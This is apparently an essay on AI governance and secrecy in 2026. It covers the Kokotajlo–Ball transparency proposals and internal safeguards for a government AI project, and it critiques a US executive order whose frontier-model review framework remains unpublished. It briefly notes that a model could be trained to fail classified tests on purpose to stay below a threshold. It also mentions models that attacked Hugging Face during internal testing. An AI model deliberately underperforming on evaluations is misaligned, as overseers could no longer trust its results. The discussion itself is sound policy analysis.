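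The instructions given to AI systems matter most to the public when those systems hold power. Kokotajlo lists some of the questions a project's leaders would have to settle, including whether the AI should always obey its official instructions or alert the public if its developers have become corrupt, and whose side it should take if the government and the company disagree. Publishing the answers would do almost nothing to help a rival train a better model, though attackers could search them for loopholes. It would also give other countries some idea of the project's purpose. Bostrom expects openness about goals to make cooperation easier when many people share those goals. But a published document doesn't prove that the developers trained the model on it, so outsiders would also have to test whether the model behaves as described.

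Records of who decided what are the least useful to a rival engineer, but they might help a spy choose whom to approach. Officials who expect their words to be published may also stop writing down their doubts. A project could reduce both problems by publishing each major decision, its date, the office responsible and a summary of the reasons, while sealing the discussion for some years. Without at least that information, voters couldn't tell whether the project had ignored a warning or never received one.

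So the argument from theft justifies hiding weights and most training methods for as long as they are dangerous. A project needs a specific reason to hide each additional item, and many of those reasons will expire. This is the sort of public rule about secrets that Dennis Thompson had in mind.

### The proposals of Kokotajlo and Ball

Kokotajlo and Dean Ball disagree about a good deal. Kokotajlo thinks AI may well end in catastrophe, while Ball has often argued against heavy regulation. In October 2024 they nevertheless published four joint proposals in *Time* magazine:

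1. A developer tells the public when a model still in development reaches a major new capability.
2. It publishes the goals and principles it is training its models to follow.
3. It publishes its safety cases, so that outside experts can criticize them.
4. The law protects employees who report dangers or breaches of these rules.

None of these requires a developer to publish weights or training methods. But competitors would hear of the developer's progress sooner, and the developer would lose some control over its reputation.

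In a later essay, Kokotajlo goes further and asks chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it even if it proves possible. Once a company's systems passed an agreed score, it would have to post the best results of its internal models on a public leaderboard. It would keep its safety case up to date and invite comments on it. Employees could post criticisms online without anyone vetting them first.

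He concedes that bad actors would learn some things earlier, and that the same small group of biased people would still make the decisions, though they would hear from a much wider range of critics. So the proposals would help a project notice errors more than they would help it act on them.

They would also fit badly into a classified project. People with access to the most sensitive secrets normally have to submit their writing to the government before publishing it, so an engineer couldn't simply post her doubts about the safety case. A promise by the project's director wouldn't be enough to fix this, but Congress could write an exception or require the project to publish an unclassified version of each safety case.

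### Safeguards inside a single project

If there has to be one government project, it could still have better internal checks than the Manhattan Project did. Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance, recommends seven features for such a project.

| Feature | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report to leaders on a schedule, after large increases in computing power, and whenever a listed capability appears |
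| Pause protocols | Staff and leaders can both trigger a halt, and each new stage needs a safety case first |
| Board oversight | Technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can refuse a training run or wider permissions for a system |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint |
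| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and prepare for theft of the weights, military threats and power grabs within the project |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check that countries are obeying a future agreement, possibly through controls built into chips |
| Automated research plan | The board limits the authority of AI systems that do research, and oversight grows as they speed the work up |

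She models the reporting schedule on the companies' own safety frameworks, which set different triggers for a new round of tests. OpenAI's trigger was a doubling of "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in methods. Anthropic's was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. If a project's effective compute grew a hundredfold, it would have to stop and test six times under OpenAI's rule, three times under Anthropic's and twice under Google DeepMind's. She would set the threshold for reporting a capability well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders have time to think before they must act.

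For emergencies, she suggests a system like CRITIC, which the American government has used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Engineers who disagreed with their managers would have a formal dissent channel that had to resolve the dispute, not just record it, and someone else could argue their case to keep them anonymous. This is close to what the imaginary evaluator working under clearance needed.

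The board is the most important of the seven because it gives someone outside management the power to stop the project. It is also the hardest to get, because a President who had started the project to beat China would have to accept a law giving technical experts that power. The project would lose time whenever they used it.

The seven features do little to reduce secrecy from the public. They move information from engineers to leaders, auditors and the board, all inside the project. If the board became timid, or the President filled it with friends, outsiders might not know. Congress could improve the design by requiring the board to publish its votes and the number of dissents it received, neither of which would help anyone build an AI system.

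### Leaving the companies separate

A government can also take much of the control it wants without merging the AI companies. Convergence Analysis, a research group, called this "soft nationalization" in a 2024 paper. On this view, the United States would get most of what it wanted from the companies through contracts, security rules, export controls and official oversight, so it would have little need to own them. This arrangement gives up unified command, because the companies keep competing and an official who wants them all to stop has to persuade or compel each one. In return, the companies can still examine each other's systems, sue the government and refuse its requests.

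Soft nationalization may be less accountable than hard nationalization, even though it concentrates less power. Nationalizing an industry would normally take an act of Congress and a public debate, but officials can build up control through contracts and existing powers without either.

Government help with security is a more modest option, and the one most relevant to the argument from theft. It is now official policy under NSPM-11, a memorandum President Trump issued on 5 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. This could include intelligence sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support.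 The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the use of AI in national security, and it also calls for making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff.

Outsiders don't yet know how much safer this has made the companies. The security reviews made public in December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, which suggests that it hasn't been enough. That supports Aschenbrenner's argument, though six months is too short a time to judge a policy that may involve rebuilding data centres. Helping several companies means paying for protection several times, and the policy depends on cooperation. It also creates a new target, because federal systems may come to hold sensitive details about many companies' models, as the Congressional Research Service warns of the related review programme.

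In an international project, each member government would want to see what it was paying for, so more people would have access to the secrets and decisions would take longer. The advantage is that the overseers wouldn't answer to one another. An American president could replace a difficult American board member, but not a French one. The project could keep its weights and methods secret from the rest of the world, but it couldn't hide a major decision from its own members.

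Intelsat, the satellite organization that Forethought takes as a model, offers some mild evidence that the leading country might accept this. The United States began in 1964 with about 61 percent of the votes, and under the permanent agreement of the early 1970s it accepted a limit of 40 percent. But losing a vote about satellites never threatened a country's survival, and a government that expected superintelligence to decide the next war would find it much harder to give up its majority. China might also see a project run by America and its allies as no less threatening than an American one.

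### The American review of 2026

Since June 2026 the United States has had a working example of state oversight without a single project. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It set up a review in three steps:

1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking abilities.
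2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The review is voluntary, and the order rules out reading it as authority for a compulsory licence. Some officials had wanted it to be mandatory. David Sacks, who still had influence in the White House after leaving it, got them to accept a voluntary scheme and a shorter review, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

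Ten days later the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with the export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release, and the general release followed on 9 July. Google also let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance in July, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

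These weeks count against the claim that safety requires a merger, because a government that owned none of the three companies delayed the best models of two of them and inspected a model from the third. But the government controlled only the models' release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. A review at that stage comes too late to prevent an accident during development, and an intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside a company before it had anything to release. The review is also mainly about hacking, and someone whose chief fear is misalignment would want the government to inspect models much earlier and check for other things.

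The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days proved too short.

### Who may read the rules

The order left the details of the review to a "voluntary framework", due within 60 days. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't describe it. The next day officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

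| Part of the system | Public? | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order | Yes | Anyone |
| The tests and the threshold for a covered model | No, classified | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The text of the framework | No, though unclassified | Officials and the companies they brief |
| The trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them | No | Not known |
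| The companies in GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and their terms | No | Not known |

Some of the contents have leaked. Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, during which the models would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used them. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are exempt, but that the administration was considering including them.

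According to Mitchell's sources, officials haven't published the framework because of national security and because the document is still evolving. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said the administration wouldn't "broadcast" a document to everyone merely because it was unclassified.

National security is a good reason for hiding the tests. A developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them on purpose and stay below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials most. Hiding the partners' names is also reasonable, since thieves could use the list to target companies with early access to the best hacking models. Neither argument applies to the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify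 the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The claim that the document is evolving is an even weaker argument for secrecy, because agencies routinely revise published rules and can date each version.

The secrecy also causes practical problems. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that American allies don't know whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry worry that companies that officials haven't briefed may not volunteer because they know too little about what they would be joining. Smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that the exclusion helps the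 big companies that have read the rules.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for the documents, alleges that Congress hasn't seen the rules either. If so, the companies under review know the rules but the people who are supposed to oversee the reviewers don't, which is the reverse of what Thompson recommended. Congress had to decide in the autumn whether to extend the legal protections for companies that share information about software flaws. GOLD EAGLE apparently depends on those protections, but the administration hadn't told the public who belonged to it or on what terms.

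### What critics want changed

Lawmakers have complained mostly about the missing rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it disappointing that the White House had blocked the release of a framework that shapes access to the most advanced models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that five Democratic senators wrote to ask what criteria officials use to assess a model and why they had restricted Anthropic's. The senators wanted Congress and the administration to write clear public rules together, in place of directives that keep changing. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations of the left and right asked the White House to release the framework in a joint letter in September.

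The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization that atomic scientists founded in 1945, objects that outside experts cannot tell if the NSA has designed a bad test or misread a result. In its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu points out that the agency's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it.

Liu's remedy keeps the tests classified. Research centres that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers and already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Liu also wants the National Institute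 of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the trusted partners, based on what a partner does. That would let a rejected hospital network or bank see why it had failed, without giving hackers a list of names. Both changes would take some extra time and money.

### Whether the review is a licence

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the voluntary system is in effect a licensing system. He made the argument in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and again in October in Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. He argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. After what happened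 to Anthropic in June, no company could treat a White House request as optional. When OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, its chief executive described the limited launch as "bad news", and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a full launch.

A defender of the system can reply that the order explicitly states that it creates no licence, that OpenAI agreed to the delay, and that the government lifted its restrictions on both companies within three weeks. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Two cases in one summer are also weak evidence for a permanent regime.

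Even so, Conner seems right about how the system works, and in one respect it is worse than an ordinary licence. A company applying for a licence can read the criteria and appeal a refusal. Here a developer has no published standard to cite, and a judge would struggle to decide whether officials had followed rules they won't disclose. Conner gives the example of an administration that, before an election, secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public wouldn't know if it had, and an honest administration couldn't prove that it hadn't.

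Conner wants the government to keep its power over dangerous models. He wants Congress to grant the President a temporary power to restrict a model, provided that the President discloses its use, courts can review it and Congress can overrule it. Anthropic has also called for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government authority to block high-risk releases, according to 高. Anthropic would therefore accept a stronger written version of the power, although it suffered more than any other company from the unwritten one. Such a law would be less flexible because officials couldn't change the rules quickly, and Congress might take years to pass it.

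The administration still hadn't published the framework by 13 October, when Conner's second article appeared. Protect Democracy had gone to court on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It is seeking only the text of the framework, the terms, the names of those taking part, and the criteria for granting or refusing access, but not the classified tests and thresholds.
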